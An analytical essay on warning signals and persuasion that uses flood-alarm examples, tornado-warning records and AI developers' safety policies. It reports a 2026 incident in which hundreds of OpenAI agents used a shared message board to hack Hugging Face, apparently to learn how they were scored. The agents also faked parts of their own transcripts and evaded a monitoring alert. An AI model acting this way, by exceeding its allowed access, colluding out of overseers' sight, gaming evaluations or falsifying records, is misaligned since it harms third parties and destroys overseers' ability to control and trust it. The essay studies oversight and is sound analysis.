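According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These cases are self-reported, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Outsiders can't calculate a miss rate from this figure without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each case was. The state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, thwarting its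 attempts to find out more.

OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports on the incident and to stronger safeguards. He also said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims, and the attorney general, as the one suing, has his own reasons to stress the danger.

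If the allegations are true, OpenAI's assurances were like the hoteliers' all-clear but without the rule that made it believable, because the public would have heard that testing was safe whether or not it was. People who knew this would have ignored the assurances, so OpenAI could have misled only those who didn't know. Bayesian persuasion assumes that receivers always know the sender's rule, so it can't describe the deception the state alleges, but it does show why a sender might be tempted to deceive.

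The complaint itself notes that OpenAI has also warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that the company called the July attack a "warning shot" for the world. These warnings don't refute the state's case, because warnings about AI in general and assurances about one company's tests are relevant to different decisions. A company could gain from both if the warnings made its products look powerful and the assurances made them look safe. OpenAI published a lot about the July attack, but that isn't strong evidence of openness, since Hugging Face already knew about the attack. Whether OpenAI disclosed incidents that no outsider noticed would be a better test.

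The suit relies on two laws, one against unfair or fraudulent business practices and one against public nuisances. A penalty for false assurances could leave a company worse off for giving a false all-clear, as the announced rule did for the hoteliers. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, which is small for a company its size. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it tests its models, and either could cost far more.

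The suit may also bring out information that no penalty would. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. That account would be something like the harbour master's log of forecasts, including the days that ended quietly. Myrow notes that the public may never see the account if the two sides settle before trial.

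## What does the public learn when several sources compete?

A lawsuit can force a sender to hand over its evidence, but a rival sender may publish evidence voluntarily. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) ask when such rivalry leaves the public better informed. A long legal tradition assumes that it always does, and the paper gives media-ownership rules, free-speech law and adversarial trials as examples.

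### Two senders in one town

Over 1,000 seasons in the drier flood town, the contractor sounds his siren before all 50 floods and in 200 safe seasons, so a flood follows 20% of his alarms, just meeting the council's threshold. Now the hoteliers' association, which wants the barriers kept in the shed, starts publishing notices too. Like the contractor, it knows whether a flood is coming, and both must keep to the rules they announce.

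In this town, the hoteliers would keep quiet if there were no siren. With the siren running, they gain by proving, in just one of the 50 flood seasons, that a flood is coming. The council puts up the barriers that season, but the other 249 alarms now include only 49 floods, or 19.7%, so it ignores them all.

The contractor can respond by dropping four of his false alarms. That leaves 245 unconfirmed alarms, of which 49 precede floods. This is exactly 20%, so the council acts on them again. The hoteliers then confirm a second flood, and the process repeats.

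| Step | Floods the hoteliers confirm | Other alarms | Chance of flood after those alarms | Seasons with barriers up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siren alone | 0 | 250 | 20% | 250 |
| Hoteliers confirm a flood | 1 | 249 | 19.7% | 1 |
| Contractor drops four false alarms | 1 | 245 | 20% | 246 |
| Hoteliers confirm another flood | 2 | 244 | 19.7% | 2 |
| Contractor drops four more | 2 | 240 | 20% | 242 |
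| After 50 rounds | 50 | 0 | – | 50 |

By the end, the council knows about every flood and every safe season. The town's average expense is 1, compared with 5 if either sender were alone.

In the theory, the senders choose their rules at the same time, not in rounds, but the rounds show why they can't settle on anything less than full disclosure. If a message leaves the council's belief between 0 and 20%, the contractor gains by splitting it into 0 and 20%. If a message leaves the belief at 20% or more but below 100%, the hoteliers gain by splitting it into 100% and something just under 20%. A belief of 0 or 100% can't be split, so only full disclosure leaves neither sender a way to gain.

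Both senders would prefer that the public learn less. The contractor earns 50 fees instead of 250, and the hoteliers put up with barriers in 50 seasons instead of none. But neither can avoid this outcome by withholding its own evidence, because the other's evidence would still be public.

*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) proves a general version for senders whose interests are exactly opposed. With a yes-or-no hazard, the public learns the truth in every equilibrium (a set of rules in which no sender would gain by changing only its own), unless the senders are indifferent to what anyone reveals. They would be indifferent, for example, if the judge set sentences in proportion to her belief in guilt.

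Competition helps less than this in the laboratory. *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021) reports that two senders together revealed more than one did, and that receivers earned more as a result, but that the senders still did not reveal everything.

### When competition can't reduce information

Each round of bidding depends on one sender being able to add to what the other has published. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalize this with a condition they call "Blackwell-connected". *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) explains that under this condition, each sender can, alone, bring about every outcome in which the receiver knows more.

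Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that if the condition holds, competing senders never reveal less than they would by colluding, whatever their preferences. If it fails, senders with some preferences reveal less when they compete. The same condition determines whether adding senders, or making their preferences less alike, is sure to increase what the receiver learns.

*Collective Sampling* (Zhou, 2023) finds the same two effects when evidence arrives over time. In its model, evidence keeps arriving until every sender agrees to stop, so the sender who most wants to continue decides how much the public learns.

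The condition fails if one sender holds evidence that the other needs. Suppose the regional agency's gauge record is in a locked file and the hoteliers have the key. Barriers are worth 230 to the agency when a flood follows, and they cost the hoteliers 50. The two would open the file if they acted together, because they would jointly gain 180 in each flood season. But when they act separately, the hoteliers keep the key, so the agency has nothing to publish and the council learns nothing.

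Senders may also be limited in how much they can report. *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (2026) gives two opposed senders limited budgets for reports. If a single sender has the whole budget, the receiver is no better off than with no reports. Splitting the budget between opponents helps her in some equilibria but not in others. In one case the senders are equally well off in both kinds of equilibrium, so they have no reason to favour the one that informs her.

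*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) shows that when senders can hide evidence but not forge it, adding a competitor never hurts the receiver but can harm others more than it helps the receiver. For example, if a rival published the regional agency's gauge readings, the villages downstream would lose more than the town saved.

*The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure* (Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues, 2025) models candidates who each decide what to reveal about their own quality, after which someone picks the best on that evidence. If the candidates' qualities are independent, the best possible result is at most a fixed multiple of the actual one, even when the candidates want different things. This is reassuring about contests between products or job applicants, but a flood siren is a different case because its rival senders describe the same river.

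### Sources with similar aims

A second contractor who earns the same fee has no reason to add information to an alarm that already gets the barriers put up. The siren can therefore stay wrong 80% of the time, however many such contractors compete.

Extra sources can even make things worse if publishing costs something. Suppose a village downstream has proof whenever a flood is coming, loses 150 if the barriers stay down, and has to spend 45 to publish. On its own, it always publishes. If two villages have the same proof, each would rather the other paid. Unless they can agree on who goes first, each will publish 70% of the time, because a 30% chance that the other stays silent means an expected loss of 45, the same as the cost of publishing. Both stay silent before 9% of floods. With ten villages, all of them stay silent before 26% of floods.

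*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) models several senders who each may or may not have evidence. When disclosing is costly, one sender's disclosure weakens another's reason to disclose, and the receiver may be worse off with more senders, or even when disclosing becomes less costly. When hiding evidence is costly instead, for instance because of a penalty, each sender's disclosure strengthens the others' reason to disclose, and an extra sender always helps the receiver.

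Jia, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Persuasion by Parts*, consider a single designer who sets the reporting rules for several sources, each of which sees only part of the evidence. In their example, a project has two parts, each equally likely to gain 1 or lose 2, and an investor accepts if she expects at least to break even. A designer who can combine the evidence can get her to accept 75% of the time, but one who must use two separate sources can do so only 60% of the time. In both cases the information is worth nothing to the investor, because she only breaks even on average when she accepts.

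### Senders who speak in turn

Gentzkow and Kamenica's result that extra senders can't reduce information assumes that senders can coordinate their evidence as closely as they like, that they speak at the same time, and that they don't choose their rules at random. In *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders*, Li and Norman (2018) show by example that dropping any one of these assumptions can let an extra sender reduce information. The two villages broke the third assumption by choosing their rules at random.

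Timing matters in the flood town if the contractor has to repair barriers after a flood at a cost of three fees. He then earns one fee when barriers go up in a dry season and loses two when a flood comes. If he were the only source, he would still run his usual siren, earning 200 fees in dry seasons and losing 100 in floods. If he and the hoteliers choose their rules at the same time, they still end up at full disclosure.

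Now suppose the contractor has to announce his rule first. He can see that the hoteliers will confirm one flood and so discredit all his other alarms, which leaves him with one fee and a repair bill of three. He keeps the siren off, and the hoteliers have nothing to respond to. The council learns nothing, and the town's average expense is 5 instead of 1. If the hoteliers went first, they would disclose everything to stop the contractor from exploiting any doubt.

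A contractor with no repair bill would also disclose everything if he went first, since 50 fees are better than none. Speaking in turn therefore does no harm when the sources' aims are directly opposed. The harm comes from the interests the contractor shares with the hoteliers.

In *Sequential persuasion*, Li and Norman (2021) prove that the receiver never learns more when senders speak in turn than when they speak simultaneously. If the hazard is either present or absent, she learns the same or less. Li and Norman also find that adding a sender who speaks before the others can't reduce what she learns. This guarantee doesn't cover adding a critic who can only respond to a company's report.

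### Two laboratories with private alarms

AI companies can both send and receive warnings. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper, models two competing laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

The first result is a "hysteresis trap". In physics, hysteresis is when a system stays in its old state after conditions have changed. Each laboratory sets its threshold for action too high because it fears losing its place in the race, so even compelling warnings don't lead the two laboratories to act together. The paper's abstract gives the results but not the payoffs behind them, so the numbers here are only an illustration.

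Suppose a safety project costs a laboratory 20 and prevents a loss of 100 if the danger is real. On those figures alone, the laboratory's threshold for starting the project is a 20% probability of danger. But if its rival keeps racing, a laboratory that starts the project also falls behind and loses another 40, so its threshold rises to 60%. If the rival has already started its own project, the laboratory gives up only the chance to pull ahead, worth 10, so its threshold is 30%.

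When the danger is between 30% and 60%, each laboratory will act if and only if the other does. Two laboratories that are already racing will therefore keep racing until the danger passes 60%, although both would prefer a joint project at any danger above 20%.

The second result is that sharing evidence may not solve this, because the rival may suspect selective disclosure and distrust the evidence. Suppose the rival puts the probability of danger at 25%. The first laboratory shows it an alarming result from a test that always detects real danger and gives a false alarm 20% of the time. If the rival knows that the laboratory ran the test once, its estimate rises to 62.5%, and it acts. If it suspects that the laboratory ran the test three times and showed only an alarming result, its estimate rises to just 41%, and it keeps racing even if the laboratory was honest.

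The rival has good reason to be suspicious, because the first laboratory gains if the rival slows down. The paper concludes that a warning is most credible to rivals who are close to verifying the evidence. They could soon expose an exaggeration, which deters it, just as the council's inspector deterred the contractor's false alarms. These rivals also need the warning least. A laboratory or government that is far behind cannot check the warning, so by this argument it has little reason to believe it.

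Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion in a different model. If a disaster would ruin both competitors whoever caused it, waiting protects neither. The size of the disaster then doesn't affect when they deploy, so a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that reveals the danger, doesn't slow the race. In the example above, a big enough danger eventually leads a laboratory to act alone, because its project protects it from its own system. The two models therefore differ in how much a laboratory's own caution makes it safer.

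Tan's result also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. He cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation can last if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Their model covers the choice to enter the race, while his starts after the race has begun.

### Two reports on one incident

On 26 August 2026 OpenAI published its report on the July attack in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a joint report the same day. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the joint report is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.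 They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free access to its models.

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to July 2026 | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July |
| Main evidence | Its own systems and staff | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, the agents' message board, and talks with OpenAI researchers |
| Warning signs that OpenAI missed | Covered | Out of scope |
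| Agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems | Covered | Out of scope |
| Whether the planned remedies will work | Plans described | Out of scope |

OpenAI set the outsiders' dates, agreed on the seven questions with them and could remove any non-public information. The reports came out at the same time, but OpenAI had read the outsiders' drafts and could take them into account in its own report, while the outsiders didn't see OpenAI's report before publication.

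OpenAI admitted embarrassing events in its own report. Its agents had been leaving each other messages since 12 May, and one of its teams noticed later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. These admissions are some evidence of openness, because they cover events the outsiders had no permission to study. But OpenAI may have expected some of this to come out, since several of its researchers told the outsiders about the agents' habit of leaving messages.

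The outsiders found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had used the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously thought that only one or two agents were involved.

The two accounts also differ on motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' search for answers to their test as a primary motive, but adds that many kept going because they misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. They base this partly on an AI system's classification of 100 agents, which they had no time to check carefully.

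The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, quotes almost none of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's shorter post quotes some. OpenAI also limited the outsiders to thirty direct quotations, so they had to paraphrase the rest.

The outsiders' most useful contribution may have been checking how much they had been shown. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more that it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. The outsiders sampled messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it, but they could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. They told OpenAI they would have to report this gap. OpenAI repeated the check, estimated that they had seen roughly 30% of the activity, and invited them back to study a larger set. The final set covers a little over 90%.

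This partly fits the theory. The outsiders were like the agency with the locked file, because they could add only evidence that OpenAI released. But OpenAI had agreed to let them describe the terms of their access, so they could always tell the public what they hadn't seen. That gave OpenAI a reason to release more, although it may have done so anyway.

The outside investigators couldn't run the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They also had to rely on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were complete as recorded. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked small parts of their own records, and the investigators couldn't rule out subtler tampering. They needed AI agents to read the transcripts, and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on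 a short leash*) that the model's analysis was very credulous about the agents' reasoning.

OpenAI's explanation of how the behaviour arose in training rests only on its own analysis. Before the investigation, METR called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues could run only GPT-5.6 Sol, the less involved of the two models, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

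The investigators' aims weren't directly opposed to OpenAI's, either. They write that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator who needs future invitations has less reason than the hoteliers to publish findings that hurt the other side.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that METR and three other groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models and safeguards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but that OpenAI can withhold information on several grounds and will choose which staff Apollo talks to. Transluce can see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves. Mother Jones' parent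 organization is suing OpenAI, but the limits the article describes come largely from the announcements themselves. In October METR had said that outside researchers should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. With that access, an assessor could look for evidence that OpenAI hadn't selected.

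## What does a false-alarm record reveal about the warner?

An outsider who can't see a warner's evidence can still count how often she was wrong. People sometimes use that count to infer what she cares about. They argue that if she raises four false alarms for every correct one, she must think a missed hazard is four times as bad as a false alarm.

The argument uses the cost-loss rule in reverse to infer how the warner weighs misses against false alarms. Under that rule, an action threshold of q means that a miss is (1 − q)/q times as bad as a false alarm, or four times as bad at the flood town's threshold of 20%. The outsider takes the share of alarms that came true, treats it as the warner's threshold, and applies this formula.

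### The average alarm and the weakest alarm

The warner's threshold is the lowest probability at which she would still sound an alarm. The share of true alarms reflects the average probability across all the alarms she sounds, so it is a mistake to treat that share as her threshold.

The town's own engineer sounds the siren at "high" or above, which gives 40 correct alarms and 50 false ones. High readings alone bring 35 false alarms for 15 correct ones, or 2.3 to one, and the engineer accepts that ratio. The engineer stays silent after raised readings, which would bring nine false alarms for each correct one. To the engineer, a miss must therefore be between 2.3 and nine times as bad as a false alarm. The true figure is four, but the engineer's choices can't narrow the range further because the gauge has no reading between "raised" and "high". The overall ratio of 1.25 false alarms to each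 correct one understates the figure because it includes the more reliable alarms that follow readings above "high".

A warner who simply follows her own threshold minds misses at least as much as her false-alarm ratio suggests, because her least certain alarm can't be more certain than her average one. For example, if the boy who cried wolf had a 10% threshold, only 45% of his alarms might be false. An outsider who saw that 55% were true and assumed this was his threshold would conclude that he minded a lost sheep less than a wasted trip up the hill, but a 10% threshold implies that he minded it nine times as much.

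### Two harbours with the same record

The lifeboat service's forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 40%. It sounds the alarm above 20%, and 70% of its alarms are false. Someone who knows only the false-alarm ratio would conclude that the service considers a miss 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, while someone who also knows the cut-off would conclude that it considers a miss four times as bad.

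Even the second answer is right only if the service follows its own threshold. For example, two harbours might have the same weather. In one, the harbour master's threshold is 20%, and the service shares her preferences, so it uses a 20% cut-off. In the other, her threshold is 30%, and the service uses a 20% cut-off because she would ignore its alarms if the cut-off were any lower.

| | Straight service | Persuading service |
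|---|---|---|
| Harbour master's threshold | 20% | 30% |
| Service's own cost-loss ratio | 20% | Anything from 0 to 20% |
| Alarm sounds when the forecast is above | 20% | 20% |
| False-alarm ratio | 70% | 70% |
| How bad the service thinks a miss is, in false alarms | 4 | 4 or more, with no upper limit |

The persuading service's false-alarm ratio reveals the harbour master's threshold, because the service's alarms come true only as often as she needs, which is 30% of the time. The cut-off sets only a ceiling on the service's own ratio. If that ratio were 25%, the service would stay silent below 25%, so the record rules out 25%, but not 19%, 5% or zero.

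The same happens with the contractor's siren. Four in five of his alarms are false, which matches the council's view that a missed flood is four times as bad as a false alarm. An outsider would attribute that view to the contractor, but he earns a fee from each false alarm.

### Telling the two services apart

If an outsider knew the harbour master's threshold and saw that alarms came true exactly as often as she needs in order to act, that would be a strong clue that the service is persuading her, though the match could be a coincidence. But outsiders seldom know a receiver's threshold that precisely, and a careful persuader leaves a margin above it.

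The service could settle the question by publishing each morning's forecast before deciding on the alarm. The harbour master with a 20% threshold would still close the port on the same mornings. The one with a 30% threshold would stop closing it when the forecast was between 20% and 30%, which is half of all alarm mornings. If the service released its forecasts only at the end of the season, outsiders could confirm the cut-off but couldn't tell the two services apart, because both use 20%.

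A change in the harbour master's costs would also help tell the two services apart. If closing the port becomes cheaper and her threshold falls by five points, the straight service lowers its cut-off by five points too. The persuading service can let the average forecast behind its alarms fall by five points. Its forecasts are spread evenly up to a fixed maximum, so this average falls only half as much as the cut-off, and the service lowers its cut-off by ten points.

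| Harbour master's threshold | Straight service's cut-off | Persuading service that loses nothing from closures | Persuading service with a cost-loss ratio of 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 5 points | 15% | 10% | 12% |
| Stays the same | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Rises by 5 points | 25% | 30% | 30% |

The last column shows how outsiders might eventually measure a persuader's own ratio. As the harbour master becomes more willing to act, the service's cut-off falls to 12% and stays there.

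This test works only if nothing else changes. In *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, for example, an agency's reputation affects how it distorts its warnings, so it could move its cut-off even if everyone's costs stayed the same.

### Tornado warnings in the United States

The US National Weather Service issues about 2,900 tornado warnings a year, according to *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*, a dataset from its parent agency, NOAA. In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia (2018) used the warnings from 1986 to 2016 to infer what the service "implicitly values".

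Between 2008 and 2011, forecasters warned of about 66% of tornadoes before they touched down. About 75% of warnings were false, or three false alarms for each correct warning, so the usual inference would be that a missed tornado is three times as bad as a false alarm.

To find the weakest warning, we need a model of the forecasters' evidence. Brooks and Correia use signal detection theory, representing the evidence as two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for storms that produce tornadoes and one for storms that don't. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate together determine how far apart the curves are and how strong the evidence must be before forecasters issue a warning.

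The false-alarm rate depends on how many times forecasters considered a warning and decided against it, which nobody records. Brooks and Correia assume that a tornado occurs in one in ten of the situations forecasters consider. They call this figure arbitrary, but think the true figure is unlikely to be as low as 5% or as high as 20%.

Brooks and Correia's assumptions imply that the weakest warning corresponds to about a 12% chance of a tornado, compared with 25% for the average warning, though they don't calculate the 12% figure themselves. A forecaster who warns at 12% accepts about seven false alarms for each correct warning. If the assumed share were 5%, the weakest warning would be at about 10%, and if it were 20%, at about 19%. If forecasters follow their own threshold, that range implies that a missed tornado is between four and nine times as bad as a false alarm. If they are persuading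 the public, these ratios are lower limits.

The record changed abruptly in 2012. The share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of in advance had reached 70% in 2011, but it averaged 51% from 2013 to 2016, and the false-alarm ratio fell too. Brooks and Correia find that forecasters were no worse at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones, but wanted more evidence before issuing a warning. In the same model, the lowest tornado probability at which forecasters would warn rises from 12% to about 18%, which implies that they went from treating a miss as about seven times as bad as a false alarm to less than five times as bad. This probably overstates the change, because forecasters also cut the usual length of a warning from 45 minutes to 30, which lowered the hit rate.

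Brooks and Correia link the higher threshold to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, especially the one in Joplin, Missouri. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, which faced no such calls, hardly changed in 2012. This comparison supports their explanation but doesn't show what the service was trying to do. It may have learned that false alarms did people more harm than it had thought, believed that the public had become harder to persuade, or simply wanted to satisfy its critics. The data fit all three motives because nobody measured the public's action threshold before and after the change.

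### When the warner works to a target

The Weather Service also reports to Congress on official targets. According to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), the current targets are to detect at least 72% of tornadoes, give at least 13 minutes' notice on average, and keep the false-alarm ratio at or below 71%. In the 12 years after 2011, the service met the false-alarm target nine times and never met the other two.

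A forecaster whose recent warnings have mostly been false may demand more evidence for the next one to bring the ratio down, however harmful she thinks a missed tornado is. An outsider could take this to mean that she cares more about false alarms than about missed tornadoes, even if she doesn't. The detection target has also changed, ranging from 67% to 76% in NOAA's data, without a corresponding change in the harm a tornado does.

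Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024) point out in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle* that the targets also treat every tornado alike. Most of the drop in detection after 2011 was among the weakest tornadoes, and Bewley and colleagues find that the service has met its notice target for the most destructive ones since 2008. Forecasters may be right to accept more misses where a miss does less harm, although strong tornadoes may also be easier to predict. Using a single figure for the harm of a miss hides the difference between missing a weak tornado and missing a strong one.

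A poor record can also come from poor forecasting. Alan Gerard, a former NOAA meteorologist, argues in *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings* (2026) that the agency stopped treating tornado warnings as its top priority and cut back on training. If he is right, some recent misses reflect weaker skills rather than a higher threshold. Brooks and Correia could separate skill from threshold because they looked at hits and false alarms together, but their data end in 2016. Bewley and colleagues couldn't explain the decline in detection or the large differences they found between local offices.

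Forecasters' thresholds for issuing tornado warnings may become easier to estimate. The National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 in a Flash* (2026) reports that the Warn-on-Forecast system, which can give up to two hours' notice of a tornado, went into demonstration use at the Weather Service in 2025. The system produces probabilities before forecasters decide whether to warn. If the service archived these probabilities with its warnings, outsiders could look for the lowest probability at which forecasters still warned. The cut-off would not be sharp, since forecasters also use radar and spotters' reports.

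### Working backwards from numerical forecasts

Economists face a similar problem with forecasts of inflation or budget deficits, where a forecaster may have good reason to aim too high or too low. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) presents a method for estimating that reason from the errors. The method starts with a family of loss functions, which are formulas for how bad an error of each size and direction is for the forecaster. It then finds the one under which her forecasts would have been rational, without using any information about how she made them.

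Suppose an engineer forecasts a river's peak height every year for ten years, and the forecast is 5 cm too high eight times and 20 cm too low twice. If the engineer considers every centimetre of error in a given direction equally bad, then forecasting too high 80% of the time means the engineer must consider a centimetre too low four times as bad as a centimetre too high.

The engineer chose a point on a scale, so we can infer from the share of her forecasts that were too high how she balanced the two risks at exactly that point. The same inference fails for false alarms because an alarm has only two settings, so its error count mixes strong warnings with weak ones.

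The answer still depends on the loss function. If the loss from an error grows with its square, the total centimetres on each side matter instead of the number of years. The engineer was too high by a total of 40 cm and too low by the same amount, so she would appear to mind both kinds of error equally.

Researchers can check a candidate loss function against other information the forecaster had. If the engineer's forecasts were too high in 80% of years overall but in every year after a snowy winter, she could have done better by allowing for the snow, and her errors can't be explained by a fixed view of how much worse it is to forecast too low than too high. Elliott and colleagues applied their method to IMF and OECD forecasts of G7 budget deficits and found that treating errors in one direction as worse than errors in the other could change whether the forecasters were judged rational.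 Patton and Timmermann derived tests that don't require knowing the loss function but do require assumptions about how the data behave. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments* (Lee and Wang, 2023) extends Elliott and colleagues' method to cases with very many possible checks, some of them invalid.

A false-alarm record poses an identification problem because different explanations predict the same data. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) showed in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* that standard tests can hardly tell an irrational forecaster from a rational one who minds one kind of error slightly more than the other.

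An engineer who believed that a raised reading meant a 25% chance of flood, when the true chance was 10%, would sound the siren at "raised" and seem more worried about floods than she is. If a forecaster shades her figures to influence her readers, the costs estimated from them would partly reflect how hard those readers are to persuade.

### Few alarms, prevented harm and unseen misses

AccuWeather counted 3,018 tornado warnings in 2025 and 3,636 in 2024, enough to estimate the false-alarm ratio to within about two percentage points if warnings succeed or fail independently. Most hazards provide far less data. If a warner has sounded ten alarms and two were correct, the long-run share of correct alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. Even under the naive inference, a miss could then be anywhere from slightly less bad than a false alarm to nearly forty times as bad.

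An alarm can also look false because it led people to prevent the disaster. Suppose inspectors issue 100 alarms about unsafe dams, engineers carry out repairs each time, and 20 dams fail anyway. There appear to be four false alarms for each correct one. But if another 20 dams would have failed without the repairs, there were 60 false alarms and 40 correct ones, or 1.5 to one. The tornado data avoid this problem because warnings don't prevent tornadoes. Warnings about banks can distort the count the other way, by causing runs that make the warnings look correct.

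The Weather Service confirms tornadoes from spotters' reports and damage surveys. If a tornado crosses empty land and nobody finds a trace of it, the Weather Service counts a correct warning as a false alarm and doesn't record a failure to warn. If one in ten of the apparent false alarms in 2008–2011 was an undetected tornado, there were about two false alarms for each correct warning instead of the recorded three.

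Outsiders can find some of these misses if they have the same evidence as the warner. In October 2026, according to Gerard, people on social media pointed out that public radar data had shown tornado debris near San Mateo, New Mexico, where forecasters had issued no warning. When only the warner has the evidence, outsiders may learn of a miss only if it does visible harm.

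## Are AI developers' capability thresholds commitments to an alarm rule?

AI developers are often the only ones with evidence about what a new model can do, since they can test it for months before anyone outside sees it. Several companies have said in writing what they will do if the tests find something dangerous. They name capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger safeguards or further duties, before any of their models reaches them.

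METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such policies, and the first policy appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more have joined since.

On paper, an AI developer that sets a capability threshold is in a similar position to the siren contractor, because it chooses a rule before the evidence comes in. The threshold works as a commitment only if the rule is specific enough to determine in advance which results raise an alarm, the developer reports what it finds, and the developer can't depart from the rule once it knows the result.

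### What the companies have promised

The best-known policies belong to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) |
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, AI that escapes control | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, AI that escapes control |
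| Thresholds | Named levels, such as CB-1 and CB-2 for weapons | "High" and "Critical" for each danger | "Critical capability levels", with earlier alert thresholds |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Google's internal review bodies |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting a trust that appoints some directors | The company | The company |

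Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI must then have safeguards before it releases the model. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well, and under the April 2025 text it must halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

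Anthropic's two weapons levels are similar. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers models that could help better-equipped groups make new weapons capable of more damage than any past chemical or biological catastrophe.

Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, much as Japan's earthquake system sets the trigger for an investigation a little below the trigger for an advisory. A model that passes an alert threshold may be close to the critical level, so Google tests it more often and prepares safeguards. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level.

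The thresholds are much less precise than an earthquake's magnitude, because "meaningfully help" has no unit. Developers test for this indirectly, with written exams on laboratory work, simulated computer networks to break into, and trials that compare novices who have the model with novices who don't. Each company chooses its own tests and decides what score would be worrying. Two honest teams could disagree about whether the same results put a model over the threshold, just as the World Health Organization's definition of an emergency fitted both March and August 2014.

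Outsiders have some evidence that the companies report honestly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and occasionally from Google, often contain things that embarrass the company. A company that cared only about reassuring people would leave those out. He also doubts that anyone could specify such a report tightly enough to stop a company determined to game it.

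### Acting without proof

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly applied safeguards without deciding that a model had crossed the threshold.

| Date | Developer | Threshold | The developer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Protections called ASL-3, against weapons misuse and theft of the model | Activated as a precaution for Claude Opus 4 |
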